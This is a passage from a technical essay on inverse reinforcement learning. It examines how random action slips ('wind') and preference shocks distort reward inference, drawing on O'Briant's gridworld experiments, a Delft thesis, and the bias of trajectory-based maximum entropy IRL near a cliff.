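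The mistake leads to wrong predictions when the available options change. If A is removed, the slipping agent aims for B and takes it 77.5 per cent of the time (0.7, plus a quarter of 0.3). The learner, having inferred equally low rewards for B, C, D and E, predicts 25 per cent for each.

Restricting the reward function beforehand gives researchers a better chance of noticing when random slips are being mistaken for preferences. O'Briant's grid has three kinds of cell, so the reward function has only three values to fit to 100 free choice probabilities, and no three values can reproduce slips scattered uniformly in every cell. But an estimator returns its best-fitting values even when the fit is poor, so someone has to check how well they match the behaviour.

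### What a slipping agent still reveals

With uniform slips and any w above zero, the intended action is the most common one in each state, and the learner can identify it from little data. But the learner can't infer from the action frequencies how much better it is than the alternatives. In the five-action example, A has an outright majority after 20 choices about 99 per cent of the time. With preference shocks, the learner would need nearly 2,000 choices before the gap between A and B was two standard errors from zero.

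The learner has to remove the slips before it draws conclusions, and those conclusions depend on how it removes them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sets out which rewards are consistent with a demonstrated policy under several assumptions about the demonstrator. We can apply three of these to the slipping agent's shares of 76, 6, 6, 6 and 6 per cent. If the executed actions are optimal, all five actions must be equally good, because an optimal agent never takes an inferior one. If the agent follows softmax with σ = 1, the gap between the most frequent action and each of the others must be 2.54. If the agent merely loses no more than some amount t on average, many rewards qualify, including the true one if t is at least 0.37, the average loss from the slips. Only this third assumption can admit the true reward here.

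A learner that knows about slips can do better by treating only the intended actions as optimal. The set of rewards that make a given policy optimal is the subject of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate its theorem in matrix form. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, and let P_a be the table of transition probabilities for action a, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Let P_π be the same table with each row taken from the intended action in that state. The intended policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

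(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse equals the infinite sum I + βP_π + β²P_π² + ... Multiplying this by R gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy from there on. Multiplying again by P_a averages these values over the states to which action a may lead. The condition is therefore that, from every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the intended action as under any other.

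Uniform action noise changes the tables. Write M for the average of the tables for all n actions. An agent that aims for action a moves according to

wP_a + (1 − w)M

If the agent knows this and plans for it, these tables replace the calm ones in the theorem. The M terms cancel in the difference, which becomes w(P_π − P_a), and the positive factor w doesn't affect the sign. The inverse keeps its M, so the condition is

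(P_π − P_a)(I − β[wP_π + (1 − w)M])⁻¹R ≥ 0

The five-action example has no future steps, so only the factor w matters. Aiming for A rather than B is worth 0.07 instead of 0.1, and A is still best. In longer problems, M can change which action is best, because a state next to a hazard is worth less to an agent that may stumble. The learner can estimate w as (np − 1)/(n − 1), where p is the share of the most common action. This gives 0.7 when p is 0.76. If the agent slips but plans as though it never will, the calm version applies.

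Both versions are linear in R with zero on the right-hand side. If R satisfies them, so does R multiplied by any positive number, which means the learner can't determine the scale of the reward however many states it observes. If two rewards satisfy them, so does their sum. The solutions therefore form a convex cone. This cone always contains R = 0 and every other constant reward, since these give an agent no reason to prefer any policy.

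Amin and Singh separate this kind of ambiguity from a more serious one. They prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, and they regard such rewards as descriptions of the same incentives. (They treat the zero reward as a special case because no observation can rule it out.) The more serious ambiguity is between rewards that make the same behaviour optimal in this environment but different behaviour optimal in another.

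How serious this problem is depends on the environment. Suppose an agent on O'Briant's calm grid ignores its slips when it plans. If we fix the centre at 1 and the ordinary cells at −1, the inequalities allow any reward from −1 to 1 for the two cells beside the centre, where the true value is 0.95. O'Briant concludes more generally that with wind, sometimes only the order of the rewards can be estimated.

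That seems too pessimistic. Suppose an agent in a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, gets a reward of y per step in cell 0, x per step in cell 10, and nothing in between. With a discount factor of β = 0.95, it intends to go left from cell 6 and right from cell 7, and it stays at whichever end it reaches. Cell 7 is three steps from x and seven from y, so β³x is at least β⁷y, and x/y is at least 0.81. Cell 6 is four steps from x and six from y, so x/y is at most 0.90. The learner still can't tell 8.5 and 10 from 0.85 and 1, but it knows the ratio to within about a tenth, because distance discounts each reward by a known amount.

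The usual method for picking a single reward from the cone is a linear programme that goes back to Ng and Russell. It maximises the margin between the observed action and the next-best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards, and it keeps every reward within fixed bounds. In the five-action example, suppose each action leads to its own cell, where the agent stays forever. The programme then gives A's cell the highest reward and the other four cells the same lower one, unless the penalty is so heavy that every reward is zero. This is the same mistake the softmax learner makes, with a different cause. The programme never confuses slips with preferences, but it selects rewards that put the runner-up far behind A, and B is actually close to A.

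Slips help the learner in one way, by showing what the agent does off its preferred route. An agent that never slips stays on that route, so a learner watching it sees the intended action only in the states along the way. For such data, Amin and Singh's formulation admits every reward that would make some completion of this partial policy optimal. This set is larger than it would be if the full policy were known, and it is a union of cones and need not be convex. When a slip takes the agent to a new state, what it does there adds inequalities that the reward must satisfy.

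### Tests for slips against shocks

Uniform slips don't depend on value, so they should make all the non-best actions in a state equally common. In the five-action example, 50 choices would include about 20 of B if the agent has shocks and about three if it slips, so even a small sample can be enough to reject uniform slips.

Ties make this test unreliable. If a slipping agent is indifferent between A and B and splits its intended actions evenly between them, it takes each 41 per cent of the time and C, D and E 6 per cent each. The agent with shocks takes the five actions 43, 39, 6, 6 and 6 per cent of the time. The learner again needs about 2,000 choices to distinguish a slipping agent with a tie from an agent with shocks and a small preference. Ties are common on a grid, so two frequent actions there are weak evidence against slips, and three or more distinct levels of frequency are better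 evidence.

Unequal shares among the non-best actions rule out uniform slips whatever the rewards are, but equal shares don't rule out shocks, because the actions might be equally good, as C, D and E are. If the shares were equal in hundreds of states, shocks could explain them only with a reward function that made the non-best actions equally good in every one of those states, which is implausible. The log-policy estimate shows that such a reward function always exists, so the learner can't reject it for fitting the behaviour badly and has to reject it as implausible.

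Changing the stakes is more informative. In the five-action example, C, D and E together make up 18 per cent of choices under either account. If we double every reward, the agent with shocks takes them only 3 per cent of the time, while the slipping agent still takes them 18 per cent. O'Briant shows the same contrast on a grid by raising the payoffs for the three kinds of cell from (1, 0.5, 0) to (2, 1, 0) and then to (10, 5, 0). An agent with shocks slightly prefers the centre at the lowest payoffs and never leaves it at the highest. With a wind coefficient of 0.7, the agent behaves the same way at all three. If the error rate falls as the stakes rise but levels off above zero, the agent probably has both kinds of noise, and the remaining error rate gives the slip rate.

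This test requires knowing that the gaps changed, for example because an experimenter doubled the payments. Comparing error rates between states is not enough, because a steady 24 per cent in every state could mean either that the agent slips or that it has shocks and the best action happens to lead by the same margin everywhere.

Neither approach can separate noise from preferences when there is only one state with two actions. Suppose the agent takes one action 85 per cent of the time and the other 15 per cent. A wind coefficient of 0.7 explains this exactly (0.7 plus half of 0.3), and so does a value gap of 1.73 with shocks of scale 1. Each explanation has one adjustable number, which can be set to match the one observed frequency. The learner can't compare the shares of different non-best actions because there is only one, and it can't see how errors vary with the value gap because there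 is only one gap. More observations would make the 85 per cent more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two explanations.

Harold Zurcher also had two actions, but he faced them at many mileages. If he had followed a threshold and slipped uniformly, the replacement rate would be flat below the threshold, jump there, and be flat again above it. If operating costs rose steadily with mileage and his choices were also subject to shocks, the rate would climb gradually. A learner can distinguish these two cases, but only by assuming that costs don't jump at one mileage.

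All of this assumes that slips are uniform, but real slips often aren't. A typist hits a neighbouring key more often than a distant one, and a robot with a worn wheel may veer to one side. If the slip rate can differ for every state and action, the shares of 43, 39, 6, 6 and 6 per cent could come from an agent that always intends A and slips to B 39 per cent of the time, or from one that always intends B and slips to A 43 per cent of the time. Even the best action is then uncertain. Unequal shares and error rates that differ between states are also no longer evidence against slips. A slip model this flexible fits every policy with every reward function, so the learner can't learn anything about the reward from behaviour without some limit on the slip rates.

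Changing the stakes within a single state still works if the slip rates in that state don't change with the stakes. This is a reasonable assumption for a robot's wheel, but it is less safe for people, who may take more care when they stand to lose more. Their slips would then become rarer as the stakes rise, just as choices driven by shocks do.

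## Gridworld experiments with preference shocks and wind

A single choice among five actions leaves out most of what makes inference hard in practice, such as future rewards, many states and a short record. The simulations in O'Briant's *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* include all of these, and because O'Briant set the true rewards, the estimates can be checked against them. The paper, dated 31 October 2024, is a job-market paper, the sample of work that new economists send to prospective employers. An earlier version of the experiments forms a chapter of O'Briant's August 2024 dissertation, *Essays in Econometrics and Machine Learning*. O'Briant's web page lists the paper as a working paper, and it doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal.

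Each simulated walk starts in a random cell of the five-by-five grid and lasts ten steps. Each estimator is run on 10, 50 or 100 walks (100, 500 or 1,000 observations), and O'Briant repeats every combination 20 times. The noise is either normal shocks or wind with a coefficient of 0.7. The estimators take as given how the grid works, the discount factor and which cells share a payoff, so on the simplest grid they estimate only three numbers. Since O'Briant rescales the estimates to run from −1 to 1, an estimator that ranks the three kinds of cell correctly can be wrong only about the middle number, the 0.95 for the two side cells.

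Wind of this sort is a plausible model of a machine. Rawat and Rust describe ε-greedy, a common way of training reinforcement learners in which the learner usually takes the action that currently looks best and otherwise picks an inferior one at random.

### Three estimators

The nested fixed point algorithm starts with a guess at the payoffs, computes the probability of the recorded actions under that guess, and adjusts the guess until the probability stops rising. It is called "nested" because the computer must solve the full planning problem for each new guess. With normal shocks, the agent chooses an action when the difference between its shock and each of the other four exceeds the corresponding gap in value. Each difference has variance 2, and any two have covariance 1 because they share the chosen action's shock. The program uses a four-dimensional normal distribution to compute the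 probability that all four differences are large enough.

The other two estimators compare tallies of visited cells and don't use the actions. A visit counts 1 on the first step, 0.95 on the second, and so on, so a ten-step walk adds up to about 8. Suppose the expert's average tally is 4 for the centre, 1 for the side cells and 3 for the rest, while an agent simulated under a random guess gets 1, 1 and 6. The expert's tally minus the simulated one is (3, 0, −3).

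Projection IRL, which comes from Abbeel and Ng, uses that difference as its next guess at the payoffs:

1. Solve the planning problem for the new guess, simulate walks and tally them.
2. Blend the new tally with the old one, in the proportion that brings the blend closest to the expert's tally.
3. Subtract the blend from the expert's tally to get the next guess.
4. Repeat until the difference is very small.

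O'Briant returns the guess whose simulated tally came closest to the expert's.

The reward guesses shrink as the blend approaches the expert's tally. Under wind the shrinking is harmless, because an agent with payoffs of (0.01, 0, −0.01) follows the same best policy as one with (1, 0, −1). But with preference shocks of standard deviation 1, such small payoffs hardly matter and the simulated agent wanders at random. O'Briant therefore rescales every guess to run from −1 to 1 before simulating.

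This remedy gives projection IRL an advantage that O'Briant doesn't mention. The true payoffs on all three main grids also run from −1 to 1, so the stretching sets the rewards to the right size relative to the shocks. The nested fixed point algorithm has to estimate that size. If the true payoffs had been (10, 9.5, −10), projection IRL would have simulated an agent far more erratic than the expert.

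Linear-programming IRL, which O'Briant bases on Ng and Russell's paper, keeps a running total m of the differences for each kind of cell. It then chooses a payoff x between −1 and 1 to maximise

m x − 1.2|x|

If m is 3, each unit of positive x adds 1.8 to the total, so the best choice is x = 1. If m is −3, the best choice is −1. If m lies between −1.2 and 1.2, any payoff other than 0 makes the total negative, so the best choice is 0. The algorithm can therefore return only −1, 0 or 1, and cannot return 0.95. The linear programme that maximises the margin over the next-best action is a different method, which needs the agent's intended action in every state. O'Briant runs the algorithm for about 200 rounds because it isn't guaranteed to converge.

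### A stable false answer and a scattered one

These are the average estimates for the side cells, whose true payoff is 0.95, with the standard deviation over the 20 trials in brackets:

| Estimator | Shocks, 100 observations | Shocks, 1,000 observations | Wind, 100 observations | Wind, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | 0.90 (0.12) | 0.94 (0.05) | −0.77 (0.25) | −0.87 (0.14) |
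| Projection IRL | 0.88 (0.18) | 0.93 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.79) | 0.58 (0.65) |
| Linear-programming IRL | 0.90 (0.31) | 0.95 (0.22) | 0.05 (0.69) | 0.10 (0.31) |

With preference shocks, all three methods do well. At 1,000 observations, linear-programming IRL returned 1 in nineteen trials and 0 in the twentieth, so its average of exactly 0.95 is a coincidence.

With wind, the nested fixed point algorithm's estimates are consistently wrong. They average −0.87, which is 13 standard deviations from the true value of 0.95. Going from 100 to 1,000 observations nearly halves their spread but moves the average further from the true value. An economist who ran the algorithm on two such data sets would get similar estimates and might well trust them.

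Projection IRL simulates the correct wind, but its payoff estimates vary widely. Their standard deviation is 0.65, compared with 0.58 for payoffs drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. Almost any payoff in that range sends the agent along the same routes and so produces the same tallies, apart from sampling error, which gives the algorithm little basis for choosing among them. This partial identification explains most of the second failure, whereas the first is due to misspecification.

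Some of the scatter probably comes from poor searching. At 1,000 observations, projection IRL assigns the ordinary cells a reward of −1 in every trial, but the centre averages only 0.94, so in some trials the side cells must have received the highest reward. An agent with those rewards would settle beside the centre, which the expert never tries to do. A better search should have ruled them out.

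An estimate can also be stable when the noise model is right. Linear-programming IRL also simulates the right wind, and at 1,000 observations it estimated the side cells' reward as 0 in 18 of 20 trials. Its penalty favours 0 whenever the tallies nearly match, so it keeps picking the same reward from the many that fit.

### Where −0.87 comes from

About half of the steps in the windy record start in the centre, because the agent gets there within a few steps and then tries to stay. With 1,000 observations, that is roughly 500 steps. The agent stays put on 76 per cent of them and moves in each of the four directions on 6 per cent, or about 30 times.

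An agent with preference shocks and the true payoffs would behave very differently. Stepping from the centre to a side cell and back lowers its return by 0.05, while stepping up and back lowers it by 1.90. With Gumbel shocks of scale 1 and the calm-grid values, it would have about a 30 per cent chance of moving left, the same chance of moving right, and about a 5 per cent chance each of moving up or down.

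The nested fixed point algorithm treats every move as a choice. Thirty moves in each direction then imply that all four neighbours of the centre are equally attractive, so the side cells must have about the same reward as ordinary ones. Since the agent stays in the centre three-quarters of the time, all the neighbours must be much worse than the centre. After stretching, such rewards become (1, −1, −1), and O'Briant's averages are (1, −0.87, −0.81).

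The record contains some contrary evidence. From a cell diagonal to the centre, the agent heads for the cell to the left or right of the centre 76 per cent of the time and for the cell directly above or below it only 6 per cent. But only about a tenth of the steps start in diagonal cells.

O'Briant describes the estimates in the chart notes as converging towards (1, −1, −0.7), which makes the side cells the worst on the grid. Slips elsewhere may explain this, though equal slips out of the centre don't. An agent that chose to enter a side cell would rather stay there than go further out, but a slipping agent stays there by accident no more often than it moves up, down or outwards. The algorithm may therefore have to assign the outer cells a higher reward than the side cells to account for so many outward moves.

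All this assumes that the data record the actions the agent carried out. O'Briant's description suggests they do, since the agent "selects among all actions" when the wind blows, and the estimates are consistent with this. If the data had recorded intended actions, they would show the agent always choosing to stay in the centre and to move from a diagonal cell to the side cell. Nothing in the data would have led the algorithm to rate the side cells as low as the rest.

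### Grids with four and five payoffs

The four-payoff grid gives the centre 1, the side cells 0.99, the corners −1 and all other cells 0.94. With preference shocks, the agent wanders almost evenly over the grid and avoids only the corners. At 1,000 observations, the nested fixed point algorithm's average estimates are 0.94, 0.96 and 0.96 for the three kinds of cell with positive payoffs. These are all close to the true payoffs, and O'Briant calls such estimates accurate, but they don't show which kind of cell is best.

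With wind, the same algorithm ranks the centre highest in every trial, even with 100 observations. Its other estimates are badly wrong. It gives the side cells −0.80, the ordinary cells −0.87 and the corners −0.36, although the corners are actually the worst. The corner estimate is probably too high because an agent that cared about the centre would seldom step into a corner deliberately, so when slips take it there, the algorithm accounts for the move by assigning the corner a higher reward. Projection IRL averages 0.99, 0.56, −0.08 and −0.84, which is the right order, but its standard deviations for the two middle values are 0.58 and 0.77.

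On the five-payoff grid, the true payoffs are (1, 0.36, 0.36, 0.33, −1). With preference shocks and 1,000 observations, the nested fixed point algorithm gets within 0.02 of every value on average, and projection IRL within 0.05. Linear-programming IRL returns (1, 0, 0, 0, −1) in all 20 trials, which matches the true values rounded to whole numbers. With wind, the nested fixed point algorithm is also consistently wrong, estimating the fourth value as −0.58 instead of 0.33, with a standard deviation of only 0.09. Projection IRL comes closest, with averages of 0.41, 0.19 and 0.16 for the three middle values, though each has a standard deviation of about 0.4.

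The timings are less favourable to projection IRL than O'Briant's abstract suggests. O'Briant reports there that it solves up to 20 times fewer planning problems and runs up to 27 times faster than the nested fixed point algorithm. Both figures come from the smallest experiment, with three payoffs and 100 observations, where projection IRL took 2 seconds and the nested fixed point algorithm took 55. With three payoffs and 1,000 observations, the times were 31 and 55 seconds. With five payoffs and 1,000 observations, projection IRL was slower, taking 386 seconds compared with 66. These results are hard to reconcile with O'Briant's recommendation of projection IRL for problems with many payoffs.

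(The nested fixed point algorithm's search on the five-payoff grid stopped after almost exactly 500 rounds in nearly every trial. This looks like a preset limit, so some of those estimates may be unfinished, although the ones with preference shocks are good anyway.)

### Multiplying the payoffs

O'Briant's explanation of why wind makes rewards hard to recover rests on the test that raises the payoffs from (1, 0.5, 0) to (10, 5, 0). O'Briant shows the resulting walks as pictures, but the chance of staying in the centre is easy to work out from the calm-grid values, with Gumbel shocks in place of normal ones:

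| Payoffs | Lost by stepping sideways and back | Stays in the centre, with shocks (σ = 1) | Stays in the centre, with wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.48 | 33% | 76% |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.95 | 48% | 76% |
| (10, 5, 0) | 4.75 | 98% | 76% |

A single setting wouldn't always be enough to tell the two agents apart. At payoffs of (4, 2, 0), both would stay in the centre about three-quarters of the time.

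The simulation doesn't support O'Briant's conclusion that under wind the learner can recover at most the order of the rewards. In all three settings the reward in the side cells is half that in the centre, so the ratios never change. The test shows that the windy agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the overall scale of its rewards. To test whether it reveals their ratios, O'Briant would have needed to keep the centre at 1 and the rest at 0 while changing the side cells from, say, 0.5 to 0.9.

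On this grid, that change would probably have made no difference either, because the agent's routes depend only on which cells are better. But in other layouts the agent's behaviour limits the ratios, as it did in the corridor with a reward at each end. O'Briant gives another example, a grid with a cliff where the windy agent passes up a payoff of 50 to avoid cells with a payoff of −1,000. It wouldn't do so if the cliff cells had a payoff of −1, even though the order of the payoffs would be the same.

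### The estimator that O'Briant left out

O'Briant also writes that with wind all three estimators appear biased, and that estimates will be biased "no matter the estimation strategy". "Biased" here covers both misspecification and partial identifiability, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats separately. The nested fixed point algorithm is biased in the ordinary sense, because it assumes the wrong noise and its estimates converge to a wrong value. Projection IRL's average of 0.58 is also about two and a half standard errors below 0.95, but many answers fit the data about equally well, so the average mostly reflects how the algorithm picks among them. With a different stopping rule, it might have been 0.2 or 0.9.

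The comparison under wind is also lopsided, because both IRL algorithms simulate whichever noise generated the data, while the nested fixed point algorithm has to work with the wrong model. O'Briant acknowledges this but doesn't try the obvious fix, which is to give the algorithm the wind's own choice probabilities (0.76 for the best action in each cell and 0.06 for each of the others). The likelihood would then depend on the payoffs only through which action is best in each cell, so all payoffs that lead to the same policy would fit equally well. The search would reach a plateau instead of a peak, and where it stopped would depend largely on where it started. It would still not find 0.95, but an economist who started it from several places would notice that many different payoffs fit the data equally well. As it stands, the experiment can't show how much of the nested fixed point algorithm's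 error comes from the wind itself and how much from the wrong likelihood. The plateau suggests that the wrong likelihood is why the algorithm repeatedly returns to about −0.87.

In the dissertation's next chapter, O'Briant applies the nested fixed point algorithm and IRL to records of New York taxi drivers' morning work in 2013. IRL's objective function was flatter, so it accepted a wider range of payoffs. Nobody knows the drivers' true payoffs, so we can't tell from the taxi data which method came closer to them.

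### Three kinds of noise in Delft

A bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology comes to a much more cheerful view of random actions. Perdikis (2023), in *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, also uses a five-by-five grid, with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Perdikis generates 200 walks, infers a reward for every cell with maximum entropy IRL, and repeats this 100 times for each kind and level of noise:

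- Random events noise replaces the agent's action with a random one, with probability p at each step. This is action noise as O'Briant has it, with a wind coefficient of 1 − p.
- Random bias noise distorts the policy before any walk begins. With probability p, each action in each cell has its probability reset to a quarter, after which Perdikis rescales the probabilities in that cell to add up to 1. All 200 walks then follow the same distorted policy.
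- Sparse noise leaves most walks alone and spoils a share q of them. In a spoilt walk, the agent takes a wrong action half the time.

Perdikis then computes the best policy for the inferred reward and checks whether it reaches the goal. With random events noise, the policy reached the goal in every repeat for p below 0.7, but failed in 2 of 100 repeats at p = 0.7 and in 17 at p = 0.8. With sparse noise, it never failed, even when the noise spoilt 80 per cent of the walks. Random bias noise caused occasional failures at p = 0.05, the lowest level tested, and failures became more common from 0.15 upwards.

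Maximum entropy IRL is closely related to the nested fixed point algorithm. Its causal version predicts the same behaviour as preference shocks, and the plain version agrees with the causal one when every move has a certain result. Both learners are wrong about slips, yet the nested fixed point algorithm looks hopeless in O'Briant's experiments and maximum entropy IRL looks robust in Perdikis's. This is mostly because O'Briant tests whether the learner recovers the payoffs, while Perdikis tests whether an agent with the inferred payoffs would get to the right place. The nested fixed point algorithm would have passed a test like Perdikis's on O'Briant's three-payoff grid, because it rated the centre highest in every trial with wind.

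Even at p = 0.8, the intended action happens 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent, so the best action still stands out where there is only one. Such noise levels are not directly comparable across experiments. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a grid where a different action replaces the intended one 30 per cent of the time. The intended action therefore happens exactly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in O'Briant's wind.

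Random bias noise is harder to explain, because its effect within any one cell is fairly mild. It can make a wrong action as likely as the best one, but never more likely. Suppose a cell has one best action, with probability 1. If the distortion resets the probability of one wrong action to a quarter, rescaling gives the best action 80 per cent and the wrong one 20 per cent. If it resets the best action as well, each gets 50 per cent.

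The damage probably comes from repeating the same mistake in the same cell. Suppose the favoured wrong action in one cell moves the agent into a wall. In each of the 200 walks that reaches that cell, the agent is liable to linger. Maximum entropy IRL fits the reward to how often the agent visits each cell, so it infers that this cell is valuable. An agent that maximises the inferred reward may then stop there and never reach the goal. Random slips cause lingering along every wall, so no single cell stands out as much.

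Perdikis also measures how far noise moves the inferred rewards, and larger shifts did not always do more harm to behaviour. The deviation reached 120 per cent with random events noise, a little over 60 per cent with sparse noise, and only about 35 per cent with random bias noise, which did the most harm. A small error in the wrong cell can evidently matter more than large errors spread over the grid. These percentages are relative to the reward that the same algorithm inferred from noise-free walks, which may itself have been some way from the true reward.

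Few newer simulations compare kinds of noise, and those that do usually have goals other than inferring a reward from walks. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses simulated teachers with uniform, Gaussian and ε-greedy errors to test a method that copies a teacher's actions without having to infer what the teacher values. The method's advantage over competing methods grew as the uniform errors got larger.

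*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) comes closer, with a robot arm that reaches for a goal. At each step, one simulated demonstrator has a fixed probability of heading for a random location, and the learner gets 100 of its demonstrations per task. Another demonstrator, with no randomness, reaches for a point whose distance from a reference point is a fixed multiple of the goal's distance from it. The learner gets only one of its demonstrations per task, since more would be identical. Averaging over demonstrations can remove the first kind of error but not the second, which a learner can correct only if it knows the multiple or has seen tasks where the true goal is known.

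*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies errors in labels that mark which of two pieces of behaviour is better. It compares eight kinds of error with uniform errors at the same rates. Uniform errors were often less harmful than errors that depended on how close the two options were, but often more harmful than errors that depended on the size of a trajectory's features. The error rate alone didn't predict how well the trained agent would do.

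## Wind that the agent plans for

On a grid with a single best cell at the centre, wind pushes the agent off course but doesn't change its plan to go to that cell and stay there. Near a danger, wind does change the plan, because a sensible agent avoids places where a gust could push it into the danger. A learner that overlooks the wind can then mistake this caution for a preference.

### The cliff grid

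O'Briant demonstrates this on a grid with rewards of 100, 50, 0 and −1,000. The agent can collect 50 and then 100 only by coming close to the −1,000 cells, which form a cliff.

With preference shocks of standard deviation 1, which are tiny next to these payoffs, the agent walks as if there were no noise. It picks up the 50 if that takes no extra step, goes on to the 100 and stays there. With a wind coefficient of 0.7, it still heads for the 100 but mostly avoids the 50. With a coefficient of 0.5, it gives up both prizes and stays near the bottom of the grid, far from the cliff.

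A rough one-step calculation explains most of this. With a coefficient of 0.7, an agent beside one cliff cell has a 6 per cent chance (a fifth of 30 per cent) of falling in on its next step. The expected loss is 0.06 × 1,000 = 60, which is more than the 50 the agent could gain.

| Wind coefficient | Chance of falling in | Expected loss from falling in | Expected payoff from trying to stay in the 100 cell |
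|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calm) | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 6% | 60 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100 | 60 |

The last column leaves out the loss from falling in. If the 100 cell has one cliff cell next to it, staying there is worth the risk at 0.7 (an expected gain of 76 against an expected loss of 60) but not at 0.5 (60 against 100). Both results agree with the simulated paths. The calculation is crude, because the safer routes also carry some risk and the loss from a fall is slightly more than 1,000. The wind may hold the agent on the cliff for another step. The margins at 0.7 are narrow enough that a slightly different layout could reverse them.

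A learner that assumes the grid is calm can explain the detours only by the rewards. If an agent on a calm grid walks around a cell when going through it would take no longer, that cell can't be better than the ones on its route. The learner infers from the walks at 0.7 that the 50 cell has a reward of 0 or less, and from the walks at 0.5 that the 100 cell does too. It also learns almost nothing about the cliff, since on a calm grid the agent would avoid a reward of −1 as reliably as one of −1,000. If the wind then died down, this learner would expect the agent to stay at the bottom, but the agent would walk to the 100 and pick up the 50 on the way.

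This learner could detect gusts from mismatches between the agent's actions and its moves. It could not detect slips this way, because the record shows the actions the agent executed, not the ones it intended, so the learner would still estimate the transition probabilities of a calm grid. The agent avoids the edge because it might slip, but to the learner it would seem to be avoiding an edge that nothing could push it over.

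A learner that knows about the wind can use the detours to estimate how bad the cliff is. Suppose it knows that the wind coefficient is 0.7 and the two prizes are 100 and 50, but not the cliff's payoff, −c. By the same rough calculation, the agent avoids the 50 only if 0.06c is at least 50, and goes for the 100 only if 0.06c is at most 76. So c lies between about 830 and 1,270. If the learner wrongly put the coefficient at 0.5, it would place c between 500 and 600. As O'Briant rightly stresses, the learner must either know the coefficient or estimate it accurately.

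*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) gives a less dramatic example, in which a simulated agent crosses a landscape taken from a satellite image. On open ground, a step succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise goes to the left or right of the intended direction. In forest, it succeeds only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in one of the other four possible cells at random, including the one behind. On average the agent advances 0.8 cells per step on open ground and about 0.13 in forest, so it has good reason to go round the forest. The reward also rises with the brightness of the image, and forest is usually darker than roads. A learner that ignores the difficulty of moving through forest will therefore attribute the whole detour to a dislike of dark cells.

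### A learner that counts on luck

A learner that knows the right transition probabilities can still infer the wrong reward function if its model uses them incorrectly. Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, has this problem in environments with random moves. It makes the probability of a whole trajectory proportional to exp(total reward) times the probability of the environment's random moves along the way. In effect, it models the agent as choosing among complete trajectories, including what the wind will do.

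Suppose an agent with a noise scale of 1 chooses once between a safe reward of 1 and a gamble that pays +4 or −4 on the toss of a fair coin. The gamble is worth 0 on average. An agent with preference shocks therefore takes it with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27 per cent. The trajectory model instead weighs up three trajectories:

| Trajectory | exp(reward) | Probability of the coin's part | Weight | Predicted share |
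|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe reward | 2.72 | 1 | 2.72 | 9% |
| Gamble and win | 54.60 | 0.5 | 27.30 | 91% |
| Gamble and lose | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.03% |

The model predicts that the agent gambles 91 per cent of the time and hardly ever loses, although the coin is fair. It gives wins far more weight than losses, as if the agent could choose how the coin lands. The error grows with the stakes. The model predicts gambling 36 per cent of the time with stakes of 1 and 58 per cent with stakes of 2. An agent with preference shocks would gamble 27 per cent of the time in every case, because the gamble's average payoff stays at 0.

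The error has an odd effect on the inferred reward. Suppose the learner knows that the safe reward is 1, sees the agent gamble 27 per cent of the time, and has to work out the stakes x. The observed odds of gambling are 1 to e. According to the trajectory model, they should be

(exp(x) + exp(−x))/2 to e

These odds match only if x is 0, so the learner concludes that nothing was at stake in the gamble. If the agent gambled even less often, perhaps because it dislikes risk, no value of x would fit its behaviour.

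Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL (2010), removes this bias. The word "causal" means that each action can depend only on what has happened so far, so the agent has to choose before the coin lands. With σ = 1 and no discounting, the two versions compute the value of an action as follows:

Causal: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s'|s, a) V(s')

Trajectory: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ p(s'|s, a) exp(V(s'))

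In both formulas, V is the log-sum-exp of the Q values, so the first is the soft Bellman equation again. For the same V, the second gives a result at least as high as the first, and the two are equal only if all the possible next states have the same value. When those values are close together, the second exceeds the first by about half their variance, so the trajectory model favours any action with an uncertain result.

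The bias is enormous beside a cliff. A 6 per cent chance of losing 1,000 has an expected value of −60. With a noise scale of 1, the trajectory formula values it at log(0.94 + 0.06 exp(−1000)), or about −0.06, and no cliff can make the loss exceed −log 0.94. A learner who uses this formula therefore can't attribute the detour around the 50 to the cliff, however large a penalty it assigns to the cliff, and has to conclude that the agent dislikes the 50.

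(Some agents do like risk. But here the liking comes from the learner's formula, and the noise scale fixes its strength in advance.)

Herman and colleagues also write that the 2008 method doesn't fully account for random transitions and that the causal version does. They tested a related method, relative entropy IRL, on their forest landscape, and it predicted the agent's walks less well than causal entropy IRL. They think the 2008 formula probably explains this, which seems plausible, but their comparison can't confirm it. Relative entropy IRL also needs sample walks from a second, known policy, and they had to generate these with estimated transition probabilities, so errors in the estimates could have caused some of the difference.

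### Fear of the cliff or belief in the wind

Another agent would take the gamble 91 per cent of the time. It has preference shocks and no special liking for risk, but it believes that its chance of winning is 91 per cent. Its choices alone don't show whether it enjoys gambling or overestimates its chance of winning.

The same difficulty arises in every environment. An agent plans with the transition probabilities it believes in, which may differ from the actual ones, p. If we write b for the believed probabilities, the earlier formula for an agent with preference shocks becomes

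r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ b(s'|s, a) V(s')

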